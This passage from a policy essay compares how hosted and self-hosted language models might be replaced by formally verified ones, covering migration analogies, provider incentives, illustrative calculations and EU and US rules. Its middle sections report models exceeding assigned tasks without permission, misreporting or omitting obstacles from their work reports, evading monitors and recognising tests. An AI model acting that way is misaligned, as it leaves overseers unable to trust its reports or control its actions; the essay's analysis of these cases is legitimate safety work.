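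The servers also started later. Widely used server software such as OpenSSL began to offer the new method by default only in 2025. A fairer comparison measures each group from when its adoption began to grow. Adoption rose from under 3 per cent to just over half of browser traffic in the 22 months after the start of 2024, and from under 1 per cent to about 15 per cent of origin servers in the 21 months after the start of 2025. The gap is smaller than the September figures suggest, but still large.

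Heise's *Cloudflare Report* attributes the rapid growth on the visitors' side to browser updates. Hardly anybody chose a browser for its key exchange.

Most of the growth on the servers' side probably had a similar cause, with owners updating their server software for ordinary reasons and getting the new method with it. So an owner who controls the machine may still adopt an improvement without deciding to, if it comes in an update they would install anyway. Improvements to open weights don't arrive this way, because the insurer can update the program that serves its model every month without changing the weights.

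### What an intermediary can do

Website owners who put a company like Cloudflare in front of their servers get the improvement on the visitors' side without changing anything themselves. *Let's stay encrypted* (Westerbaan, 2026) cites a survey in which 41 per cent of the million most popular websites supported the new method in February 2026, up from 28 per cent eleven months earlier. Westerbaan, a researcher at Cloudflare, adds that many servers sit behind such a company, so the survey partly measures what a few large companies have switched on.

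Cloudflare has offered the post-quantum method on the second connection since September 2023. At first it started with the old method unless the customer changed a setting, and a server that preferred the new one had to request it. Cloudflare now makes the choice automatically, and *Automatic Key Exchange*, by Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit, describes how. Cloudflare tests each origin server with a few short connections, each offering a single method, to see what it supports. If the server can use the post-quantum method, Cloudflare starts using it for a small share of the real traffic, and goes back to the old method if too many connections need a second attempt. It repeats the tests every day so that it notices when an owner has updated a server.

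Customers don't have to do anything. Of the first million or more domains, about a third now prefer the post-quantum method. Post-quantum connections to the servers in this group rose from about 25 billion to 45 billion a day, and much of the growth came from Cloudflare's change. The scans also found thousands of servers that could already use the new method but had not used it in any observed traffic.

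Cloudflare's automatic upgrade is more careful than the one Microsoft applies to hosted models, because Cloudflare checks that each customer's system can cope before the switch and reverses the change if it can't. It can do this because the connection either succeeds or fails, which gives the test a clear result.

However, Cloudflare doesn't control the owner's server, so it can't use a method that the server lacks. Some owners also block the new method unknowingly, because a list of permitted methods they once wrote by hand still overrides the newer defaults. Kim found a similar habit among developers, nearly all of whom had written a model's name directly into their code.

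A customer can tell Cloudflare to accept only post-quantum connections. If the server doesn't support them, every connection using the current version of the encryption protocol fails. Ahmad and colleagues advise against the setting unless the customer has a strict policy to follow. Retiring a hosted model without a replacement similarly breaks an application that isn't ready, but the customer doesn't choose the retirement.

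On 3 December 2026, Cloudflare brought forward its deadline for becoming fully post-quantum from 2029 to 2027, because AI-accelerated research had made the move more urgent (Cloudflare, 2026). It can do this for the systems it runs, but Westerbaan expected in March that getting post-quantum support above 95 per cent on its customers' servers would take many years.

### The harder half of the migration

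Key exchange was easier to upgrade because two computers can offer both the old and new methods and use the better one they share. Websites also need new certificates, the digital documents that prove a server's identity. Westerbaan's summary slide from March 2026 listed no deployment of post-quantum certificates.

Some servers won't have a new certificate for years, so browsers will have to keep accepting the old kind. An attacker with a quantum computer could then forge an old-style certificate and impersonate even a website that has upgraded, unless browsers have some way to know that the site should no longer be using the old kind. Engineers have proposed several ways to do this, but they need the cooperation of certificate issuers, browser makers and website owners.

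Substitution could have the same problem. Suppose the insurer buys a verified assistant but keeps its old model as a backup for questions the new one declines. Somebody who wants to misuse the old model can then reach it by asking a question the new one will decline. An institution gets the full benefit of a guarantee only when it removes the unverified system, a step the tax authority had failed to plan for in 105 of 107 cases.

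### Where models differ from older software

A language model should be easier to replace than a 50-year-old tax system. The tax system contains decades of rules, often in code that few programmers today can read, and other systems depend on its exact data formats. The insurer's model doesn't store customer records or policy documents, and it only exchanges text with the software around it. Most of the projects in Kim's study needed only small edits to change models.

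COBOL stays in service in large part because rewriting it is expensive and risky. Replacing a model avoids most of that expense and risk, so GAO's list is not a good basis for predicting that banks will be running Llama 3 in the 2070s. But institutions may not replace a model even when it is cheap to do so, as the long use of GPT-4o among Datadog's customers suggests. They may also become more attached to a model over time, as they fine-tune it, write more prompts for it and get used to checking its typical mistakes.

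The comparison with older software is too optimistic about how easily a replacement can be checked. Amazon could replace its engine invisibly because there were only three possible answers, so a computer could decide whether two answers were the same. Two replies to the customer with the burst pipe might share hardly a phrase and both be correct, or differ only by a "not" that makes one of them wrong. If the insurer ran a new model alongside the old one to compare them, almost every pair of replies would differ, and somebody would have to judge which differences mattered. Verint's automatic marker was too unreliable to do this without human checks.

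The insurer also wouldn't want the new model to match the old one exactly. Amazon set out to preserve the old engine's behaviour, milliseconds included, but a verified model that gave all the same replies as the insurer's old one would repeat all its bad advice. The insurer would be buying the new model for some of the differences, while others will be regressions like those Xu and Wu measured between OpenAI's models. Only someone who knows the insurer's business can tell which are which. A provider could prove that a new model never reveals customer records and install it for everyone overnight, and still not know whose application it had broken.

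For this kind of testing, the owner of a frozen deployment is better placed than a hosted customer. It can run the old and new models side by side on its own customers' questions for as long as it likes, and keep the old one available for months after the switch, as Amazon did for a month. A hosted customer can do this only until the retirement date. Self-hosting is therefore more convenient for an institution that wants to replace its model carefully, but GAO's evidence suggests that institutions lack the will to do so more often than the means.

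The part of the insurer's system most like Amazon's engine is the one that decides which documents the assistant may see. An employee or customer either has the right to open a file or doesn't, and the insurer could specify the rules exactly. A verified component could enforce them in front of any model, old or new. This resembles the post-quantum method, which kept the old key exchange and added a new one, so nobody had to give anything up to adopt it. A provider that also runs its customers' document search could add such a component for all of them at once. Each institution with a frozen model would have to install its own, but could do so without changing the weights.

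## Would forced retirement bring in a verified model or only a newer one?

If a provider wanted all its customers to use a verified model, it could retire the old model and make the verified one its designated replacement. The insurer and the thousands of other organisations renting the old model would then have to move, so nobody would need to persuade them to plan a project or find a budget.

### How fast one decision could spread

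Suppose a provider retires every model 18 months after launch and will launch only verified models from now on. Every customer will have to leave the unverified models within 18 months, when the newest of them retires. If equal numbers of customers use models of each age, half will have to move within nine months. By comparison, the US agencies that GAO audited are taking many years to replace their old systems.

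Some customers could move even faster. Microsoft gives users of preview models at least 30 days' notice, then upgrades their deployments or shuts them down. Its government clouds typically carry only one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap when a new one arrives. All the government departments using an unverified model could therefore move to a verified one within about a month.

That would leave little time for testing. Commercial customers who reserve capacity also get only about 30 days to try a replacement in their own region.

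### The provider decides what counts as best

The power to force retirement also lets a provider move all its users to whatever model it likes, and every general-purpose replacement so far has been unverified. But providers have never had a verified general-purpose model to choose, so this record is limited evidence of whether they would choose one. What they say about their choices is better evidence.

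Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before a model retires. It says AI is improving so quickly that a replacement named earlier might no longer be the best one available when customers have to migrate. It doesn't define "best", but it points customers who want to compare models to a leaderboard of benchmark scores. A verified model that was less capable than unverified models could easily rank below them on that leaderboard.

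OpenAI's announcement of its newest models, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, similarly promotes better professional work, coding and computer use at lower cost. The section on safety and alignment (whether a model does what people intend) comes near the end, just before the prices.

Microsoft names successors late, which makes planning harder. When the insurer adopts a model, it can look up the shutdown date 18 months away, but it won't know the official successor for more than a year. It can't count on the successor being a verified model, and if it isn't, the insurer has only three or four months to object or find an alternative. However, late naming means that a verified model could become available five months before a retirement and still be chosen. If Microsoft had already committed to another model, the verified one might have to wait for the next cycle.

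### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which was more capable than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, but less safe in some ways. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October. According to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model should have been a major improvement, especially at handling tasks without human help. In internal tests, however, it went beyond its assigned tasks without asking permission and misreported what it had done.

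OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (2026) reports that the new model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of staying within its authorised scope and one of reporting its actions. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) adds that neither of the newspapers that broke the story gave a new release date.

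So a provider can hold back a more capable model on safety grounds, even one it had scheduled for the following month. A month earlier, OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It wanted to strengthen its safeguards after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

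But rejecting an unsafe model is easier than adopting a verified one that costs more or does less. OpenAI went without an improvement for a few weeks, during which it could keep selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old and the most capable model it had released widely. A provider that replaced its best model with a weaker verified one might lose sales for years.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses OpenAI's safety report on the new model. OpenAI found that it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. This resembles one of the faults that kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. The fault may well have been much milder in GPT-6.2 Astra, but the published accounts don't allow a direct comparison.

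A newer model can be safer than an earlier one but harder to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) compares GPT-6 Astra with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks. GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour, and was also better at resisting attempts to trick it. But its written reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information, and when testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra was even better at evading them in some tests.

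When a provider moves a customer from one model to the next, the customer may therefore see fewer failures of one kind and more of another, so the insurer can't assume that each retirement brings it closer to a safe assistant.

### Why a proof doesn't carry over to the next model

Even if a provider released a verified model, the provider would eventually retire that model too. The proof wouldn't automatically apply to the successor, because a proof about a neural network is about one particular set of weights. The limits a verifier computes for each unit depend on those weights, and further training changes them.

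Sometimes part of the old work is reusable. Suppose a verifier has proved that a classifier's score for the right label beats every other score by at least 0.3 on all allowed inputs. If somebody can also prove that the new weights change no score by more than 0.1 on those inputs, the right label still wins. Its score could fall by 0.1 while a rival's rises by 0.1, which leaves a lead of at least 0.1. In general, the result carries over if

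m > 2δ,

where m is the proven margin and δ is the largest possible change in any score. A light fine-tune might meet this condition, although proving the limit on δ requires analysing both networks together. It is of little use for a model trained from scratch, whose scores may differ by far more.

OpenAI released or updated its models six times in the 75 days from 3 September to 17 November 2026, about once every two weeks, not counting specialised models for images or cybersecurity. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and GPT-6 Sol and Luna later that month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), dated 7 October, covers an update to those two models, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 26 October, covers another model, GPT-6.1 Terra. The company's *Deployment safety* page lists a further update to Luna, dated 29 October. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)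 came out on 17 November with the two GPT-6.2 models.

Any release that changed the weights would need new proofs about them. A provider that verified every release would have to release models less often or verify something other than the weights.

### Could automated proving keep pace?

A provider would need only one verified model to offer whenever an old one retires, even if it released a dozen unverified models in the meantime. For a typical customer, a retirement happens only every year and a half or so. Microsoft promises that a model's weights stay fixed once the model is generally available, and that security patches to the surrounding software don't affect its outputs, so one proof could cover a model's whole service life.

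Automation makes this more plausible. After Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the length of a proof no longer rules out verifying a new model every year. An AI could also start from the proof for the previous model and repair the steps that no longer work. People have to write and check the specification, which is the hardest part of their work, but it could often stay the same from one model to the next. For example, "No customer record leaves the company" means the same thing whichever model the insurer uses.

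Some proofs, like Amazon's for its authorization engine, don't depend on any model's weights. If the insurer's replies pass through a gate proven to keep customer records from unauthorised recipients, the proof still holds when the provider changes the model behind the gate.

A new model may still make an old guarantee less useful. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover all the future effects of a system that matter to the safety specification. Suppose the insurer's old assistant only wrote replies, while the new one can also use a computer. The new assistant could put a customer's record into a web form without writing it in a reply. The specification would stay the same, but people would have to extend the world model and the gate to cover the new route. This would happen often, because providers advertise each generation partly on its new abilities.

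Reusable proofs seem able to keep up with frequent releases if the property concerns the software around the model. Nobody can yet prove properties of a large model's own behaviour, so speed is a secondary problem there.

### When sellers upgrade more than buyers want

Forced retirement gives a provider regular opportunities to bring in a verified model, so it matters why providers replace models as often as they do. Economists studied a similar question about ordinary products long before hosted language models existed.

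Waldman (1993), in *A New Perspective on Planned Obsolescence*, considers a monopolist that sells a durable product and can later introduce a new one that makes the old one less valuable. Once customers have paid for the old product, the seller no longer bears its loss in value, so it introduces new products too readily. Customers who foresee this will pay less for the old product, so the seller could be better off if it could commit to introducing fewer new ones.

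Renting is the standard remedy for this kind of problem, because a firm that rents out its old product loses income when that product becomes less valuable. Hosted models are rented, so Waldman's argument applies to them less directly. But customers own the prompts, tests and habits they have built around a model. Retiring the model destroys part of their value, and the provider bears none of that loss unless customers leave.

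*The Neo-Luddite's Lament* (Ellison and Fudenberg, 2000) models software upgrades where the new version can open files made with the old one, but not the other way round. Each person who upgrades makes the old version less useful to everyone who exchanges files with them, so some users upgrade even though they would have preferred that the new version never appeared. The seller may also release an upgrade to attract new customers even when existing ones would be better off without it. The file problem hardly matters for language models, because the insurer can keep using its model when a rival changes to another. The incentive to attract new customers matters more, since a provider has to keep releasing better models to win them, and the old models take up chips that the new ones could use.

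A provider can gain by retiring a model too early. Suppose, using made-up figures, that retirement saves the provider £1 million, while its customers spend £3 million on migration and get £1 million of extra value from the newer model. Together, the provider and customers lose £1 million. The provider earns £10 million from these customers. If 8 per cent of them leave, the share of migrations in Kim's sample that went to another provider, it loses £0.8 million in revenue. It still gains £0.2 million overall, so it retires the model. If 15 per cent left, it would lose £1.5 million in revenue, so it would keep the model running.

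A provider generally retires models too often when retiring them saves it money, customers pay most of the cost of moving, and few of them will leave. All three conditions seem common for hosted models, though nobody has published the figures needed to work out how premature a typical retirement is.

If the goal is to move customers to verified models, too many upgrades could be better than too few, because every retirement is another chance to switch. But frequent retirements also leave less time to verify the next model, and may push customers who are tired of migrating towards open-weight models they can freeze.

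### What would make a provider choose the verified model?

Providers would adopt a verified model without special help if it were cheaper and better than its rivals. If it cost more to run or did less, a provider would choose it only when the gain from the guarantee exceeded the extra cost plus the profit lost from customers who left.

Some of the gain could come from higher prices, since a bank might pay more for a model that provably can't send records outside the company if this saved it from paying for other controls. But customers have little reason to pay extra unless they can tell that the proof applies to the model they are renting. An outside auditor with access to the provider's machines could confirm that the proof matches the weights in use. OpenAI supports California bills on independent safety assessments and on standards for AI auditors. A regulator or large customer could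 also refuse to do business without such a proof, which would give providers a stronger reason to offer a verified model than a modest price premium would.

Providers could also save money on other safety measures. OpenAI monitors all tool use by GPT-6 Astra outside the company for signs of misbehaviour, at what it calls "significant compute cost". A verified limit on what the model could do with tools might let OpenAI monitor less.

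Guarantees also become more valuable as tests become less reliable. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that tests cannot easily rule out a system that recognises when it is being tested and behaves well for that reason. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this awareness than GPT-6 Astra. He expects tests to become more misleading, so he takes similar scores as a sign that OpenAI is losing ground. His reading is pessimistic, but a provider that shared it would have good reason to pay for a proof.

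Competition could instead discourage providers from replacing retired models with verified ones. In April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported criticism of OpenAI's safety framework, which said "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI has since begun rewriting the framework and may drop that line, but the competitive pressure will remain. A provider that moved its customers to a slower verified model would give them a reason to consider a rival when they already had to migrate. Few customers change provider, which gives it some protection but equally protects a provider that chooses a cheaper unverified model.

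A provider might compromise by selling the verified model to banks and hospitals and making a more capable unverified one the designated replacement for everyone else. Most customers take the designated replacement, so the verified option would mainly help those who already wanted a guarantee.

The provider would also choose which property to prove. Dalrymple and colleagues think society should ideally decide through collective deliberation which risks a specification allows. A provider deciding alone might choose an easy property to prove and advertise the model as verified. If the proof covered only crashes, the insurer's new model would have much the same risk of bad advice as the old one.

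### A worked example

A simple calculation shows how willing providers would have to be for forced retirement to work better than self-hosting. All its numbers are illustrative assumptions. It covers the period after verified models become available and affordable, and it assumes that everyone starts on an unverified model.

Hosted models retire every L years. At each retirement, there is a chance q that the replacement is verified. For now, assume that customers who get a verified model keep having one. An unverified customer stays unverified through one retirement with probability 1 − q, and through n retirements with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The expected verified share is therefore

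1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

Owners of self-hosted models replace them at a yearly rate h, and a share v of the replacements are verified. At any moment, unverified models give way to verified ones at a rate of hv a year, so after t years the verified share is

1 − e^(−hvt).

Over one retirement interval, the unverified share shrinks by a factor of 1 − q for hosted models and e^(−hvL) for self-hosted ones. The two routes do equally well just after each retirement if these factors are the same, which happens when

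q = 1 − e^(−hvL).

If L = 1.5, h = 0.25 and v = 0.8, hosted models retire every 18 months, while owners replace a self-hosted model every four years on average and choose a verified one 80% of the time. The break-even value of q is then about 0.26. Owners get about a third as many chances to switch, so the provider can break even while being about a third as likely as an owner to choose a verified model.

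After 4.5 years, the verified share is 59 per cent for self-hosted models. Hosted models go through three retirements in that time. If each retirement has a 0.5 chance (q) of bringing in a verified model, their verified share is 87.5 per cent; if q is 0.1, it is 27 per cent. Which route does better depends almost entirely on the provider's attitude to verification.

It also depends on the owners, and nobody has measured h for institutions. If they replace a model only every ten years on average (h = 0.1), the self-hosted share falls to 30 per cent and break-even to 0.11. The value of v may also be too high. Verint chose its replacement carefully, but it also cared a great deal about speed and price. If owners picked a verified model only half the time, with h still at 0.25, the self-hosted share after 4.5 years would be 43 per cent.

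### If verified models get retired too

So far, the calculation has assumed that nobody ever goes back from a verified model to an unverified one. Hosted customers might have to. Let r be the chance that a verified model's successor is also verified, and s the verified share after one retirement. After the next retirement, the share is

rs + q(1 − s).

The table shows the share after 4.5 years, with L, h and v unchanged and the same r applied to replacements of self-hosted models. In the last row, whether the current model is verified has no effect on its replacement, so r equals q for hosted models and v for self-hosted ones.

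| Chance that a verified model's successor is verified | Hosted, q = 0.5 | Hosted, q = 0.1 | Self-hosted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87.5% | 27% | 59% |
| 90% | 78% | 24% | 57% |
| No better than for an unverified model | 50% | 10% | 54% |

The last row reverses the result for q = 0.5. A hosted customer in that row has a verified model half the time, no matter how many retirements occur. Self-hosted models do slightly better because owners, though slow to replace unverified models, choose verified ones more often and then keep them for years.

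The hosted route therefore depends on repeated verification. If proofs are easy to repeat, r will be close to 1 and customers will mostly keep the guarantee. A provider might heavily publicize one verified model, then replace it with a newer, unproved one, if each proof takes a special effort.

### If some customers leave

Some hosted customers will respond to a retirement by moving to open weights. The estimates below again assume that verified models stay in place. They also assume that at each retirement a tenth of the customers still on unverified models leave to run an unverified model themselves, which they then replace as slowly as other owners do. With q = 0.5, these departures lower the verified share of the original customers after 4.5 years from 87.5 to 80 per cent. With q = 0.1, they raise it from 27 to 29 per cent, because these customers are more likely to reach a verified model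 by choosing for themselves than by waiting for a reluctant provider.

The real effect could be worse than this, because the customers who leave may be those who most dislike changing models. They would then replace their own models less often than the average owner.

### If everybody moves together

The hosted percentages above are averages. If a single provider retires a model and moves all its customers to the same replacement, either all of them get a verified model or none do. With q = 0.5, the figure of 87.5 per cent means a one-in-eight chance that nobody has a verified model after three retirements. With q = 0.1, that chance is 73 per cent. By contrast, if a thousand owners of self-hosted models decided independently, close to 59 per cent of them would almost certainly have a verified model.

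A provider's decisions are also unlikely to be independent. If it rejects one verified model because of the cost, it will probably reject the next for the same reason. Suppose a provider is equally likely to be keen (q = 0.9) or reluctant (q = 0.1), and we don't know which. The average chance at the first retirement is still 0.5. After three retirements, however, the expected share is 99.9 per cent if the provider is keen and 27.1 per cent if it is reluctant. The average is 63.5 per cent, compared with 87.5 per cent if the decisions were independent, so the hosted route loses most of its advantage over the self-hosted 59 per cent.

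Having several providers would reduce the risk of getting no verified model, but only if they made different decisions from one another. They compete for the same customers and would probably face similar verification costs, so if one refused, the others might well refuse too. A rule or a big customer that changed one provider's decision could change several providers' decisions at once.

If hosted customers moved together to a verified model whose specification left out something important, they would all have the same gap in their guarantee. The provider could then correct it for all of them at once, whereas each owner of a self-hosted copy would have to install the correction.

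## What could get a frozen open-weight model replaced?

Only the insurer can retire its frozen model, so the model stays in service until the insurer chooses to replace it or somebody gives the insurer a strong enough reason to.

### If the owner wants to switch

An owner who has decided to switch can test a verified successor beside the old model for as long as it likes, and the switch itself may not take long. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told congressional investigators that it had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese open-weight models, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It estimated that replacing one of them, which was embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. Nobody has tested these estimates, and DoorDash had an interest in not looking dependent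 on Chinese models. Still, they are consistent with Kim's finding that most projects need only small edits to change models.

But an owner with no deadline can put off even an easy replacement for years. DoorDash could apparently have dropped most of its Chinese models within days but saw no reason to.

A frozen model might be replaced because outsiders find a fault in it, and open weights make faults easier to find. Researchers can copy the file, look inside it, run millions of prompts in private and repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the most capable of its time. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) mentions researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt referred to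 politically sensitive topics. An insurer would be unlikely to test for that itself, and it might never hear of the discovery, because the developer of an open-weight model has no complete list of users to warn.

A frozen model is also a stable target for verification. Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on its own API for 14 months, so a proof about its weights that took two years would have arrived too late for most customers. A proof about a frozen model would stay useful. SentinelLABS found one compressed format on 48 per cent of the exposed Ollama servers it scanned, and warned that a single flaw could affect many of them at once. The same uniformity would let many owners rely on one proof, as long as their files were identical.

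For now, this advantage is mostly theoretical. Qwen3-32B, the model Verint chose, has more than 200 times as many parameters as the largest network in the 2026 verification competition, and having the weights doesn't close that gap. If someone did prove the old model safe, its owner would no longer need to replace it.

### The House report on Chinese models

The best recent example of an attempt to replace open-weight models concerns where they were made, not whether anyone has proved them safe. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models.

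They looked at Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. IANS reports that one of them handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

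The chairmen's foreword says only that replacing adapted copies of AI models "can take months of work". Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the warning as several years and billions of dollars of public money, but in the foreword those figures describe telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace it.

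DoorDash's six months is consistent with that. The evidence therefore suggests that replacing one deeply embedded model takes months, and replacing most others takes much less time. Removing Chinese models from the whole economy could take years, mainly because somebody would have to find them all and persuade or compel each owner to act.

None of the report's 12 recommendations is law. The chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. According to Bot Mutiny, the contract ban would have a narrow waiver process. An unverified American model would satisfy both rules. The chairmen also propose an American programme to build open-weight models, partly because the best American one placed tenth in a ranking they reviewed, behind six Chinese models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026),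 which announced the findings, also says the committees examined whether American companies have to choose between expensive or proprietary US models and cheap, capable Chinese ones.

A rule requiring verified models would face the same difficulty, because owners will resist giving up a model that works if the permitted ones cost more or do less. A bill that Congress advanced in September takes a milder approach, promoting American open models and publicising the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

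On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). It said businesses across the economy benefit from them, including through lower AI costs.

In July, before the report came out, nearly 200 American startups asked the Trump administration to use targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban, which they said would destroy hundreds of companies and hand the market to Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *Startups urge Trump not to ban Chinese open-weight AI*). The same week, 32 companies and industry groups issued a joint statement, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It concedes that modified versions of a released model are "difficult to trace or reverse" but opposes prohibiting open weights. OpenAI signed it, as did Nvidia, Microsoft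 and Meta (Xinhua, 2026, *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models*).

Another argument in the statement is that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. That would be a fairly strong objection to a verification rule that only two or three closed providers could meet. If developers also released verified weights for download, owners could comply without giving up control of their machines.

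### What buyers can demand

A large customer can refuse to deal with suppliers that use a particular model. Governments have the most power to do this because they buy so much. Since August 2020, US law has generally barred federal agencies from contracting with companies that use Huawei or ZTE equipment as an important part of any system, even one unrelated to government work. A similar rule for AI could cover models running on a supplier's private servers, where no model developer can retire them.

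The purchasing ban was not enough to get all the equipment removed, and Congress still had to pay rural carriers to remove theirs. A company that sells nothing to the government can ignore the government's purchasing terms.

The General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, has been drafting new rules for purchasing large language models. It took comments from contractors until 3 August 2026 (Robles 2026, *GSA's draft AI procurement rule has improved but needs further reforms*). If verified models become affordable, such rules would be an obvious place to require them. Contracts expire, so a new requirement could take effect at each renewal and give suppliers a deadline for replacing frozen models, which they otherwise lack.

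A private buyer can do the same on a smaller scale. An employer that buys insurance for its staff could require the insurer to use a claims assistant that provably cannot send staff records outside the company. The insurer would accept if the contract was worth more than the cost of switching.

### What sector regulators can demand

Regulators have forced owners to replace software when the regulators knew where every copy was. After two crashes, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019. From November 2020 it let each aircraft return to service once its operator had installed new flight-control software and made other required changes. Airlines complied because every airliner has a registration number and cannot fly in secret, but a language model on a private server has no such number and can easily run unnoticed.

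Financial regulators have less visibility than aviation regulators, but they know which firms they supervise and can ask to see those firms' records. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks and most insurers since January 2025. Its definition of a legacy system includes any system that the supplier no longer supports but the firm still relies on. All but the very smallest firms must assess the risks of their legacy systems at least once a year.

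A frozen model whose developer has moved on could well meet that definition. The insurer would then have to review it every year, which is more than most owners of old models do now, but could still decide each time to keep it. The regulator might push harder for replacement after a serious incident or once a verified alternative was on sale.

### Why the EU AI Act may favour leaving a model alone

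The EU's 2024 AI Act puts its heaviest duties on a list of high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, decisions about public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance for individuals. Answering questions about burst pipes is not on the list, so the insurer's main duty is to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine. If the insurer used the same weights to help set life insurance premiums, it would also have to manage risks, keep technical records and arrange human oversight.

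The Act exempts a high-risk system from those duties if it was on the market or in service before a cut-off date, unless its design later changes significantly. The 2024 text set the cut-off at 2 August 2026. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to delay the rules for the listed uses until 2 December 2027. The European Commission's proposal for the delay tied the cut-off to the date the rules start, so a later start would exempt more systems.

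The Act's preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", meaning a change that was not planned for in the system's original assessment and that either affects its compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Replacing the model would probably count, since an older system may never have had an assessment where a replacement could be planned for, but moving the same weights to a new server probably would not.

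The exemption therefore gives the owner a reason to keep the old model. The insurer avoids the new duties as long as it leaves its unverified pricing model unchanged, but it would probably take them on by installing a verified successor. Lawmakers could weaken this incentive by letting a proof count towards the paperwork that the Act requires.

Public authorities get less protection, because high-risk systems intended for their use must comply with the Act by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed them. A benefits office with a frozen model will have to reassess it by then, but the Act doesn't require a proof, so the office could comply by improving its records and supervision.

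The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models fall on the developer. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot retrieve copies that others have downloaded. National authorities can order an owner to stop using a system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, but only if they know it exists.

### Security support for products with a model inside

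The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software and connected devices sold in the EU, and its main duties start on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to deal with security flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and tell buyers when that period ends.

If the insurer bought a finished assistant containing an open-weight model, the seller would be responsible for security flaws in the whole product, including third-party parts. The seller might have to update or replace the model if that was the only way to fix a serious flaw. If the insurer instead downloaded the weights and built the assistant for its own use, the Act would not require anyone to support it, because nobody would have sold the insurer a product.

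The Act defines a security flaw as a weakness that an attacker could exploit. An assistant that reveals another customer's file in response to a crafted message might have such a flaw, but bad advice about a burst pipe wouldn't qualify. The buyer may also keep using the product after support ends, as the agencies did with Microsoft's old operating systems. The Act could even keep some old models in service longer, because a seller that has promised five years of security fixes can't abandon the product after two.

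### Courts and insurance companies

An affordable verified model could change what courts regard as reasonable care. In the 1932 *T. J. Hooper* case, a US appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole trade can be too slow to adopt an available precaution.

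A customer whose kitchen flooded after she followed bad advice could make a similar argument against an insurer that kept its old model. Her case would depend on whether the verified model's proof covered that kind of advice. A guarantee that the model never leaks records, for example, would not have prevented the flood.

The EU's new product liability rules are less help in getting a frozen model replaced, because they state that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists. They apply to products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Liability has its strongest effect after somebody wins a case, so courts might create little pressure during the first few years of verified models.

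Liability insurers could act sooner. After ransomware losses rose around 2020, many cyber insurers made cover conditional on multi-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity at login. They knew from past claims how much weak logins cost them. There are no comparable figures yet for verified and unverified models, so insurers may find it easier to exclude losses caused by AI altogether. The model's owner would then bear those losses, which would also give it a reason to switch, but only if it noticed the exclusion.

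### Licences and serving software

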